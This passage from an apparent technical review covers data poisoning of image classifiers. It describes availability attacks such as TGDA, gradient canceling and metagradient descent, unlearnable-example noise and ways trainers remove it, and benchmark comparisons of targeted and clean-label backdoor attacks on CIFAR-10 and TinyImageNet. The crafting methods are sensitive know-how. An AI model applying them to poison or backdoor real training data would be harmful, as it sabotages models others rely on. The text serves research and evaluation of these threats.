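$$g_c(w)+r\,g_p(w)=0 .$$

Weights that misclassify the clean data also fit them badly, so $g_c(w)$ is large and the poisons have to cancel it. In linear regression this is easy, because an extreme poison can have an arbitrarily large gradient. A tiny share of poisons can then produce any weights at all. In logistic regression, Lu and colleagues prove that a poison can contribute at most about 0.278 to the cancellation, measured along $w$. The attacker therefore needs

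$$r\ \ge\ \frac{\langle w,\,g_c(w)\rangle}{0.278},$$

and this many poisons are enough if their inputs can take any value.

For example, suppose a logistic classifier has a single weight $w$ and predicts the positive class when $wx>0$. Every clean example has $x=1$ and belongs to the positive class. Any negative weight then misclassifies all of them.

| Weight the attacker wants | Poisons per clean example, any input allowed | Poisons per clean example, inputs between −1 and 1 |
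|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| −0.5 | 1.12 | 1.65 |
| −1 | 2.63 | 2.72 |

An attacker needs the fewest poisons to produce a model that is only slightly wrong. But using only 0.19 poisons per clean example requires input values of about 12.8, far outside the clean data. If the inputs must stay in the normal range, the best poison is an ordinary example with the wrong label, and the attacker needs more of these than there are clean examples.

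Lu and colleagues saw the same advantage in aiming for a less confident model on real digits. They halved their target weights, which makes a logistic classifier less confident without changing its predictions. With 3% poisons, the accuracy loss rose from 23 to 44 points.

For neural networks, the theory gives only a necessary condition for reaching a particular set of weights, and an attacker who just wants low accuracy doesn't need a particular set.

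### Attacks on a few percent of the data

Huang and colleagues turned MetaPoison into an availability attack by changing only its loss, from the loss on one target to the average loss on random batches of held-out images. The poisons raised the error rate by a few percentage points, whether the attack aimed at every class or only at birds. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss covering so many images puts too many constraints on the poisons. By comparison, the targeted attack still had a double-digit success rate with five targets.

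Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack for this goal, which they call total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). The attacker trains a second network, a generator, that takes a training image with its label and returns an altered image. The labels never change. The crafting program alternates between two updates:

1. Estimate how a change in the poisons would shift the weights that training settles on, and how that shift would change the loss on validation images. Update the generator to raise this loss.
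2. Train the surrogate for 20 steps on the clean data and the current poisons.

The estimate in the first update has the same form as Koh and Liang's influence formula, but the program recomputes it as the surrogate changes. Because the attacker adjusts one generator instead of thousands of images, crafting time does not grow with the number of poisons. Lu and colleagues first train the generator to reproduce its input, so the poisons start out looking like real pictures. The attack was much weaker without this step.

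On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.95% to 89.41% by adding 3% poisoned images, and took 162 hours on eight GPUs. MetaPoison, adapted to the same goal and given the same budget, lowered accuracy to 92.90%. Adding mislabelled images lowered it to 94.79%.

The attack has to maximise the victim's loss on images outside its training data, so it needs the computation-heavy estimate of what training will do. Maximising the loss on the training data itself, poisons included, would be simpler, but the attacker can raise that loss by making the poisons hard to fit while the network still classifies clean images correctly. When Lu and colleagues tried this simpler attack on the digit network, its accuracy rose from 99.13% to 99.55%.

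Their 2023 attack, gradient canceling, avoids that estimate by fixing the destination in advance. The attacker produces bad weights $w$ by overwriting a trained network, then adjusts the poisons' pixels to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|g_c(w)+r\,g_p(w)\big\|^2 .$$

This resembles gradient matching, but it uses gradients at the weights of a bad network instead of a good one, and it tries to bring the total gradient to zero so that training does not move away from those weights.

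With 3% poisons, gradient canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points, to about 81%. Gradient matching, adapted to the same goal, lowered it by 6 points. On TinyImageNet, gradient canceling reduced accuracy by 13 points. Adding more poisons had little further effect. Even with as many poisons as clean images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 18 points.

The bad weights themselves would have lowered accuracy by 21.69 points. According to the two-class formula, reaching them takes 1.29 poisons per clean image. Lu and colleagues report this figure because it predicts their experiments better, but the bound they prove for ten classes is about four times lower, at roughly a third of a poison per clean image. A 3% budget is far below both figures, yet it caused more than half of that loss. The threshold therefore marks when a particular bad model is out of reach, but does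 not limit how far accuracy can fall.

However, these poisons did not have to be valid images. Like some of the poisons in the example above, they could have pixel values outside the normal range, which an image file cannot store. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisons to the range of the clean data, the convolutional digit network lost 5.9 points of accuracy instead of 9.6. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reran gradient canceling on CIFAR-10 with valid pixel values and a budget of 2.5%, and accuracy fell by less than one point, from about 92% to 91%. The paper attributes the smaller drop to the pixel limit, but it also used a different network and a shorter training run, which may explain part of the difference.

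### Differentiating through a whole training run

That paper introduces metagradient descent, which optimizes the bilevel problem directly. It computes the exact derivative of the trained model's loss with respect to the poisons by differentiating through every step of training.

Let $s_t$ be the state of training after step $t$, meaning the weights and anything else the optimiser keeps. Each step $h_t$ turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$ and may depend on the poisons $z$. If $\phi(s_T)$ is the final model's loss on validation images, the metagradient is

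$$\frac{d\phi}{dz}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},z)}{\partial z}.$$

The first factor measures how the result of one training step affects the final loss, and the second measures how the poisons affect that step. The program has to compute the first factor backwards from the end of training, so it needs the states in the reverse of the order in which training produces them. Saving every state takes too much storage for a large model. Letting standard software record every operation would take even more, reaching terabytes even for a small network trained on digits.

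The remedy is an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. Suppose a run has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. The program keeps state 0, trains to state 4 and saves it, trains to state 6 and saves it, and takes one more step to state 7. It uses states 7 and 6, then deletes them. Next it goes back to state 4, recomputes state 5, and uses both. Finally it returns to state 0 and handles states 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same way. This takes 12 training steps instead of 7, but the program never holds more than four states at once.

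REPLAY divides the run into $k$ segments, divides each segment into $k$ smaller ones, and so on. It stores about $k\log_k T$ states and runs the training about $1+\log_k T$ times. For a run of 10,000 steps with $k=10$, it stores about 40 states instead of 10,000 and takes about five times as many training steps. The program must fix every source of randomness, such as the batch order and the crops, so that repeated steps produce the same states. Unlike Maclaurin and colleagues' method of running gradient descent in reverse, REPLAY does not have to recover digits lost to rounding.

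Differentiating through a training step also takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary gradient computation. One metagradient therefore takes as much computation as several training runs, and the attacker must compute a new one for every update of the poisons.

### Why an exact derivative can be useless

When the researchers applied REPLAY to standard training, the metagradients were often infinite and gave little help in optimisation. The computation was exact, but a derivative describes only what happens after an infinitely small change. Take the function

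$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

Over distances much larger than 0.01, $f$ rises with a slope of about 1, but its derivative, $1+10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. Someone who wants to increase $f$ by moving $x$ by 0.1 would get the wrong direction from the derivative nearly half the time. In standard training, the trained model's loss depends on the training pixels in a similarly jagged way.

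The paper calls a training procedure metasmooth if its metagradient changes slowly as the data change, and gives a cheap test for this. Train three networks with the same random numbers, one on the original data, one after moving the pixels a small distance in a random direction, and one after moving them twice as far. Call the resulting weights $\theta^0$, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. The score is

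$$\hat S=\frac{\sum_i d_i\,\operatorname{sign}(\theta^1_i-\theta^0_i)\,\operatorname{sign}(\theta^2_i-\theta^1_i)}{\sum_i d_i},\qquad d_i=|\theta^2_i-\theta^0_i| .$$

The score is 1 if every weight moves in the same direction in both steps, and −1 if every weight reverses direction in the second. The test doesn't require a metagradient.

The researchers used this score to compare versions of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The score improved when they made the layers wider, moved batch normalisation before each layer's nonlinear function, and scaled down the network's final output. For the attack, they also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. The score also predicted how much an attacker could raise the validation loss by following metagradients.

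### From 92% to 78%

The attack starts with 1,000 ordinary images from the 40,000 in the training set, a budget of 2.5%. In each round, the program trains a new network from random weights on reshuffled data that include the current poisons. It then computes the metagradient of the loss on a random batch of validation images, moves the poisons a fixed distance in the direction that raises this loss, and clips the pixels to the valid range.

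Accuracy on test images fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. This 14-point drop is more than five times the percentage of the data that the attacker changed. TGDA's drop was less than twice the percentage that it changed.

The attack is not clean-label, because it optimises the labels as well as the pixels and lets each pixel take any value between black and white, however far that is from the base image. The attacker therefore needs control over the labels. Optimising the labels may account for part of the attack's advantage over gradient canceling, which leaves labels unchanged in Lu and colleagues' version.

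A real attacker cannot make the victim train smoothly, so the researchers tested the finished poisons on a standard version of the same network. Adding the poisons to its training set lowered its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the effect remained, although this is an easier test than using an unfamiliar architecture.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Budget | Accuracy | Pixel limit | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
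| TGDA | 3% | 95.0% → 89.4% | None explicit | Unchanged |
| Gradient canceling, as first reported | 3% | 95.0% → 81.2% | None | Unchanged |
| Gradient canceling, rerun with valid pixels | 2.5% | 92% → 91% | Valid range | – |
| Metagradient descent, smooth training | 2.5% | 92% → 78% | Valid range | Optimised |
| Metagradient descent, standard training | 2.5% | 92.8% → 82.6% | Valid range | Optimised |

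These results weaken Huang and colleagues' case for looking only two steps ahead. They argued that later steps distort the derivative and that an exact derivative would overfit the poisons to one training run. They were right to expect problems from looking further ahead, since standard training gave unusable derivatives, but smoother training fixed this. Overfitting did not make the attack fail either, because the attacker trained a new network for every update, much as MetaPoison restarts its surrogates.

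Results for TGDA also suggest that a longer look-ahead helps availability attacks. Lu and colleagues describe TGDA as the limit of unrolling infinitely many steps, and it did more than twice as much damage as MetaPoison with the same budget. However, TGDA puts no explicit limit on pixel changes, and none of these experiments varied the length of the look-ahead alone. A short look-ahead is best understood as a way to save computation. It may well be a handicap for availability attacks, because the damage has to last on thousands of images while training on clean data keeps correcting it.

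### Altering all the data

Lowering accuracy is easier for an owner who publishes a whole dataset, because they can poison every example. The poisons then have no clean gradient to cancel in the equation above. An attacker who adds poisons to a clean dataset leaves the clean examples in place. Even if they add as many poisons as there are clean images, they control only half of the resulting dataset.

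*Unlearnable examples* are images that an owner has altered, usually too faintly for people to notice, so that networks trained on them do badly on ordinary images. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced a version called error-minimising noise. The owner chooses perturbations $\delta_i$ that make the images as easy as possible to fit:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

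The owner alternates between training a surrogate network and adjusting the noise, and both steps lower the same loss. Lowering the loss this way hinders later training because examples that a network already fits contribute almost no gradient. A network that can fit the noise therefore gets little signal for learning what a frog looks like. The noise can differ for each image or be the same for a whole class, and it can cover the full image or a small patch. Owners can also protect private pictures with noise made on a public dataset.

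Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues did the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). As Lu and colleagues describe the method, the owner freezes a trained network with weights $\theta_0$ and looks for the perturbations that raise its loss the most:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta_0),\,y_i\big).$$

The results are adversarial examples with their correct labels. If the noise gives dog pictures features that networks associate with cats, a new network trained on those pictures learns to link the features with "dog" and may then misclassify real cats.

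Noise that makes images easier to fit and noise that makes them harder to fit both ruin training. The latter makes images harder to fit only for the frozen network. A new network can learn to associate a certain kind of noise with a certain label.

### Noise as a shortcut

Yu and colleagues proposed in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022) that these attacks work by giving networks a shortcut. They found that the attacks' noise is almost linearly separable, which means that a linear classifier can identify an image's class from the noise alone. A network can then fit its training data by using the noise, which clean test images don't contain.

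A small example shows how complete the effect can be. Suppose each image consists of two numbers and belongs to a class $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The first number is real evidence of the class. It equals $y$ in 90% of images and $-y$ in the rest. The second is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, independent of the class. The owner then adds $2y$ to the second number.

| | First number | Second number | Accuracy using the first | Accuracy using the second |
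|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Correct in 90% | +1 or −1 at random | 90% | 50% |
| Altered images, class +1 | Correct in 90% | 1 or 3 | 90% | 100% |
| Altered images, class −1 | Correct in 90% | −1 or −3 | 90% | 100% |

After the change, the sign of the second number always matches the class. A support vector machine finds the linear classifier with the widest margin between the classes. Here its weights are 0 for the first number and 1 for the second, because any weight on the first number would narrow the margin for images where that number indicates the wrong class. The classifier labels every altered image correctly, but its accuracy on clean images is no better than chance.

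Such noise works like a separate backdoor trigger for each class, except that nobody adds the trigger at test time. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect when they patched every training image of one class. When every image carries the pattern, the training set contains no evidence that the pattern is unreliable.

### What happens when some images stay clean

If the owner in the example leaves a fifth of the images unaltered, the second number is right for all the altered images but only half of the others, or 90% overall. The first number, which is the real evidence, is at least as accurate, so it becomes useful in training again. A neural network can be even more accurate by relying on the pattern where it is present and on the object everywhere else.

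Lu and colleagues measured this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested error-minimising noise and a simplified version of TGDA that alters existing images instead of adding new ones.

| Share of training images altered | Accuracy with error-minimising noise | Accuracy with simplified TGDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.22% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.80% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 91.85% |
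| 80% | 86.85% | 85.77% |
| 100% | 19.93% | 16.65% |

Almost all of the damage comes from raising the share of altered images from 80% to 100%. Error-minimising noise nearly destroys training when it covers every image, but in a separate test with a budget of 3% it lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points, so it is ineffective as a small-budget attack.

The computation is also easier when the attacker controls all the data. Maximising the training loss failed when most images were clean, but it is a sensible objective when the attacker alters every image. With this simplification, altering the whole dataset took 1.8 hours, compared with 162 hours for the attack that adds 3%.

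To find out whether the noise has protected an owner's pictures, one would compare a network trained on all the data with one trained on the clean pictures alone. If the two are equally accurate, the noise has protected the pictures, even if that accuracy is high. For example, a network that reaches 87% accuracy with a fifth of its data clean may have learned almost everything from that fifth and nothing from the protected pictures.

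The owner also doesn't always need to add noise to the whole dataset. *Unlearnable Examples* reports that the noise can protect a single class, and includes a case study on face recognition, where each class is one person. Someone may control most photos of their own face, but pictures that friends post without the noise, or that were already online, are clean examples of the same class. The table suggests that a modest share of these could undo much of the protection.

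### Can the trainer remove the protection?

*Unlearnable Examples* reports that error-minimising noise resists common data filtering methods. Adversarial training is a stronger countermeasure. According to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), the owner's noise minimises the loss on the images exactly as published, but small further changes to them can still raise it a great deal. A trainer who makes those changes during training restores the large gradients that the noise removed, so the network learns from the images.

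The paper's reply is to prepare for such a trainer. Its robust error-minimising noise solves a problem with three levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon_u}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|\le\varepsilon_a}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the owner's noise and $\eta_i$ is the worst change that the trainer might add. The owner looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after that change. This makes the shortcut harder to disturb, but the owner has to guess $\varepsilon_a$, the size of the trainer's changes. A trainer who allows larger changes may overcome the noise, and the owner can strengthen it only so far because the picture still has to look normal. However, adversarial training takes more computation than standard training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

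The trainer could also compress the images, which takes much less work. JPEG compression saves space by storing fine detail less exactly, and noise of a few levels per pixel is mostly fine detail, so compression should weaken shortcuts that depend on exact pixel values. An owner who expects compression could use broad, smooth patterns, which survive it better, though the trainer could then try removing colour or evening out the brightness. Each of these countermeasures also removes some real detail, so it is worthwhile only if it removes more of the noise than of the object.

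The trainer has the advantage of acting after the owner. Lu and colleagues mention a criticism from *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit and others, 2022) that such protection gives "a false sense of security". An owner has to choose the noise before publishing a picture and cannot change copies that others have already downloaded. The trainer can keep those copies and try every architecture and training method that appears later, so the noise has to work against all future networks as well as today's.

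Robust noise does not overcome this objection, because the owner can design it only against methods they can foresee. The picture must also remain useful to people, so it still contains information about what it shows, which a learner that recognises objects more as people do could use. The noise can still delay a trainer or raise the cost of using the data, which may be enough for pictures that lose their value quickly. It is less suitable for pictures of faces, because a face stays recognisable for decades and the protection may last only until the next generation of models.

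## How the attacks rank under equal test conditions

Several groups have run gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, on CIFAR-10 with victim models trained from scratch. The success rates in the table below range from 26% to 100%. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), for example, reports that the attack worked in 35 of 100 tests.

| Source | Conditions | Success |
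|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Bound of 8, average over three architectures | 26% |
| *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* | 100 tests | 35% |
| *SAGE* | Bound of 8, ResNet-18 | 75% |
| *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* | ResNet-18, airplane targets only | 79% |
| Geiping and colleagues | Bound of 16, ResNet-18 | 90% |
| *SAGE* | Bound of 16, ResNet-18 | 95% |
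| *SAGE* | Bound of 22, ResNet-18 | 100% |

MetaPoison was the weaker attack in the one experiment that ran both, even though its published 72% is higher than the other attack's 26%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the original tests of four well-known attacks (feature collision, Convex Polytope, Hidden Trigger Backdoor and the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues) and found that they had little in common. Feature collision and Convex Polytope were tested only on networks pretrained with Adam and without random crops and flips, although most image classifiers train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and use both. The smallest perturbation bound in each paper was 8 levels for the clean-label backdoor, 16 for the hidden trigger and 25.5 for Convex Polytope, while feature collision had no bound. The feature collision tests mostly tried to make networks classify airplanes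 as frogs, and the Convex Polytope tests tried to make them classify frogs as ships. The tests also used few trials: 30 for feature collision, 50 for Convex Polytope, and ten for the hidden trigger's test on random CIFAR-10 classes. With ten trials, the standard error can reach 16 percentage points.

### Rerunning the original experiments

To find out how much these choices matter, Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated one original setting for each attack. They ran 100 trials per attack, each with a random target, a random poison class and one of ten pretrained networks.

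| Attack | Poisons | Victim network | Layers the victim trains | Bound | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | Small AlexNet | All, from pretrained weights | None | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | 5 | ResNet-18 | Last only | 25.5 | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | Narrow ResNet | All, from scratch | 16 | 86% |
| Hidden trigger | 800 | Modified AlexNet | Last only | 16 | 69% |

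These baselines match the original papers' settings more closely than their results. When Schwarzschild and colleagues restricted feature collision to airplanes and frogs, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 53% for random airplanes in the original paper. Their own figures show that the choice of classes has only a moderate effect on success, although they call it dramatic. Convex Polytope did 5 points worse on its original pair than on random pairs, which is about one standard error, and feature collision did 12 points worse, so an easy pair does not explain either attack's reputation.

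Some baselines used victim networks that classified poorly. The small AlexNet labeled only 74% of ordinary test images correctly, while a ResNet-18 trained with crops and flips gets 95%.

### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one part of each baseline and measured the success rate again.

| Change | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
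|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalised inputs, crops and flips, with Adam | 42% | 37% | – | – |
| Normalised inputs, crops and flips, with SGD | 51% | 12% or 19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
| Bound of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |
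| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | – | – |

Convex Polytope lost most of its effect with SGD, though the paper gives two figures for its success rate, 19.09% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. The first figure cannot come from 100 trials, but 21 successes in 110 would round to it.

Feature collision's success fell from 92% to 42% when the networks used normalised inputs, crops and flips but still trained with Adam. Switching to SGD then raised it to 51%, a difference small enough to be chance. For this attack, the table therefore doesn't support Schwarzschild and colleagues' conclusion that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. SGD did further reduce the success of Convex Polytope.

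The clean-label backdoor fell to 1% because this baseline put one small patch in the lower right corner, which random crops and flips make useless. The 1% result is therefore for a version of the attack that its inventors had already replaced with one that puts patches in all four corners.

Mirroring the target tests whether the attacker needs the exact photograph. Feature collision almost always failed on the mirrored image, and Convex Polytope succeeded less than half as often as on the original. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on how well the attacks would do in the physical world, where a new photograph differs in many more ways. But the baseline networks had trained without flipped images, so their training did little to make the features of an image and its mirror image similar. The attacks might succeed more often in this test against networks trained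 with flips.

The effects of the changes are not additive. Convex Polytope reached only 12% or 19% in the row with SGD but 33% in the final benchmark, even though the benchmark also trains with SGD, crops and flips and has a tighter perturbation bound. The benchmark pretrains on different data, a change that alone had raised the attack's success rate to 100%, and it allows more poisons in a larger training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success can depend strongly on dataset size even when the share of poisons is fixed at 1%.

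### "Clean" poisons with visible damage

Some of the original attacks needed changes too visible for the images to count as clean. In one example from the reruns, feature collision made a cat unrecognisable, so its label no longer matched anything a person could see. In another, Convex Polytope covered an airplane in heavy noise. That image could still deserve its label, but a reviewer would probably notice the noise.

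Limiting the change to 8 levels cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%, so most of its success in this setting came from changes larger than the usual bound allows. Convex Polytope fell only from 88% to 80%, so the extra noise in its airplane images was mostly unnecessary when the attacker knew the victim's network.

### The common benchmark

In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues limited pixel changes to 8 levels and gave every attack the same targets and base images. The benchmark has two modes. In transfer learning, the victim freezes a network pretrained on other data and trains a new last layer. On CIFAR-10, that layer trains on 2,500 images, including 25 poisons. In from-scratch training, the victim trains a whole network on the full dataset, with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and 250 on TinyImageNet.

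In the table, "known" means the victim uses the exact network the attacker has, and "unknown" means it uses one of two other architectures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, known | CIFAR-10 transfer, unknown | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, known | TinyImageNet transfer, unknown | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
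| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

The benchmark has no transfer results for gradient matching because Geiping and colleagues did not design it for that setting. Tom Goldstein, who co-created the benchmark, had also worked on feature collision, Convex Polytope and gradient matching, so the low scores for the two older attacks did not come from a rival group.

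Two rankings are clear. Bullseye Polytope is by far the best attack on a frozen network that the attacker knows, and gradient matching is by far the best on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $N$ trials is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For gradient matching's 26%, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26\times0.74}{100}}\approx 0.044,$$

or 4.4 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 17% to 35%, far above every other attack in that column.

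That calculation is slightly too cautious. The 26% is an average of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, with 100 trials on each. The standard error of the average is 2.4 points if the three sets of trials are independent and 4.0 if they are perfectly correlated. A more serious problem is that the average obscures the large differences between the networks. When Geiping and colleagues ran the same test, they got an average of 29.67%, because their poisons succeeded more often on MobileNetV2.

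The other attacks' from-scratch scores on CIFAR-10 are too low to rank. The two polytope attacks together succeeded nine times in 600 trials. Even without an attack, a ResNet-18 with 95% accuracy will give a random target the attacker's label about 0.6% of the time, if its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong labels. Convex Polytope's 0.7% is about the same. The hidden trigger attack's overall score of 2.7% also doesn't match the 1.7% average of its results on the individual networks (0%, 4% and 1%).

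The same caution applies to transfer learning on unknown networks. These networks are only 75% to 80% accurate, so a random target would get the attacker's label 2% to 3% of the time without poisoning. The appendix gives success rates of 3.5% to 4.5% for every attack except Bullseye Polytope. These rates are lower than those in the main table and barely above the rate expected without poisoning.

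How two attacks rank can also depend on the number of poisons. Convex Polytope beat feature collision with 25 poisons in the known-network test on CIFAR-10, but with 250 poisons feature collision reached 93% and Convex Polytope 49%.

### Does Bullseye Polytope really lead on TinyImageNet?

The TinyImageNet trials are too few to establish whether Bullseye Polytope outperforms gradient matching, which would reverse their order on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials per attack because each one requires training a large network. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 (44%) and gradient matching in eight (32%), a 12-point difference with a standard error of nearly 14 points.

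Later tests suggest that the two attacks are about equal on this dataset. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* ran both on VGG16 networks trained from scratch, using targets from one class and two labels chosen by the attacker. Across six groups of targets, gradient matching succeeded an average of about 67% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 62%. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG13, gradient matching was much stronger. For targets of medium difficulty, it succeeded 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the label, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded at most 3% of the time.

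It is less certain why Bullseye Polytope does so well on TinyImageNet, but the networks' low accuracy is a more likely reason than the larger share of poisoned images. The networks are much less accurate on TinyImageNet, about 60%, so many targets are already close to another class. The benchmark also lets the attacker poison half the images in a class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10, but the attack still worked in the later test with only 50 poisons, a tenth of a class.

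*SAGE* also reports a partial rerun of the benchmark, with 20 trials per attack. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 30% of the from-scratch trials on TinyImageNet, which is compatible with the original benchmark's 44%. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8, it succeeded in all 20 trials against known frozen features, while feature collision succeeded in three. Gradient matching's 75% on a ResNet-18 is harder to reconcile with the original 45%. The gap is almost three standard errors even though both tests used the same bound, budget and architecture, so the shared protocol evidently did not remove every difference between laboratories.

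The choice of targets could distort the rankings. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* compared images that clean networks learn early and reliably, which are hard to poison, with images that they learn late, which are easier to poison. Against a frozen network, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% of the hard targets, while feature collision succeeded on only 28% of the easy ones. Bullseye Polytope's lead in that setting is therefore too large to be explained by an unlucky draw of targets.

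The paper recommends reporting success on the hardest targets instead of an average, because security should concern the worst case. This is a sensible way to judge an attacker who must hit one particular image. But the worst case for a defender is an attacker who can pick an easy image from many, so a low success rate on hard targets is not reassuring by itself. Reporting success on both hard and easy targets would cover both kinds of attacker.

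### Witches' Brew against MetaPoison

MetaPoison is missing from the benchmark table, and neither *SAGE* nor *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* includes it. The best comparison comes from Geiping and colleagues, who tested both MetaPoison and their own attack on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poisoning budget. They used ten random targets and trained eight victim models from scratch for each target.

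| Attack | Six-layer network, bound of 32 | ResNet-18, bound of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope's objective | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision's objective | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

On ResNet-18, the gap between gradient matching and MetaPoison is 47.5 points, about five standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. The feature-based attacks had different results on the smaller network, where they worked even though the victims trained from scratch. Gradient matching's lead over Bullseye Polytope on that network is less than one standard error.

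Geiping and colleagues invented gradient matching and also ran this test, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. They are unlikely to have mishandled MetaPoison, however, because all five of its creators also worked on *Witches' Brew*, and the team used MetaPoison's original code. Some bias remains because they tuned gradient matching for these conditions, although on different targets, while MetaPoison's settings came from earlier experiments with a bound of 8 and an additional colour shift. MetaPoison apparently overfitted at a bound of 32, so its result for the six-layer network comes from a run with a bound of 16.

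Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 40% to 90% for MetaPoison at the same budget, including 72% on a ResNet20. Several differences could account for the lower figures in the comparison:

- The original victims trained without crops, flips or weight decay. Crops and flips had only a modest effect on MetaPoison, so they probably explain part of the gap but not all of it.
- Gradient matching crops and flips its poisons while crafting them, whereas the original MetaPoison algorithm does not.
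- The original poisons could also shift an image's colours. Geiping and colleagues describe their own conditions as a different threat model, with only the pixel bound.
- The original 500 poisons came from a larger set of 5,000, which made them more effective.
- Success varies widely between targets, and the two papers used different ones.

The original choice of classes is a less likely explanation because both of MetaPoison's class pairs were about average. The network design cannot be the whole explanation, since the six-layer network closely resembles one that Huang and colleagues used.

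Gradient matching is therefore probably the stronger attack on realistically trained victims, and it takes far less computation. How much stronger is uncertain, because nobody in these comparisons retuned MetaPoison for the new conditions. MetaPoison's score on the benchmark with a bound of 8 could be higher or lower than gradient matching's 26%.

### Do low scores make backdoors weaker?

Neither backdoor attack had a success rate above 10% in the benchmark. For several reasons, this does not establish that backdoors are weaker than targeted attacks.

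The benchmark applies the bound of 8 to the whole poison, including the patch. A patch that shifts pixels by at most 8 levels is almost invisible, and Turner and colleagues needed four times as many poisons when they reduced their patch to 16 levels. Limiting the patch makes the poisons comparable in appearance, but it removes much of what the clean-label backdoor relies on. Targeted attacks avoid this disadvantage because they don't use a patch.

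Backdoor success also depends heavily on the patch's design. In the baseline setting, the clean-label backdoor's success rose from 86% with a 3-by-3 patch to 100% with an 8-by-8 patch. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced its patch with the one from the hidden-trigger attack, resized to 3 by 3, success fell to 2%. The hidden-trigger attack reached 69% with its usual 8-by-8 patch but only 33% with a 5-by-5 patch, the size the benchmark allows.

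Newer backdoors do much better. *SAGE* tested four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, each with a 1% budget, on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with crops and flips. One, Narcissus, needs no knowledge of the victim's training set. The attacker trains a surrogate model on a different public dataset plus images of the target class, then searches for a single pattern that pushes any input strongly towards that class. The other three come from Wicked Oddities, which keeps an existing trigger and chooses which images to put it on, since some images make much better poisons than others.

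| Backdoor | Share of triggered images with the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% |
| Wicked Oddities with the BadNets trigger | 89.7% |
| Wicked Oddities with the Blended trigger | 93.8% |
| Wicked Oddities with the SIG trigger | 93.7% |

These rates are averages over ten runs, each on 9,000 test images. They are higher than the 75% for gradient matching in the same paper, but this comparison is also unequal because the backdoors used their own published settings instead of a common bound of 8.

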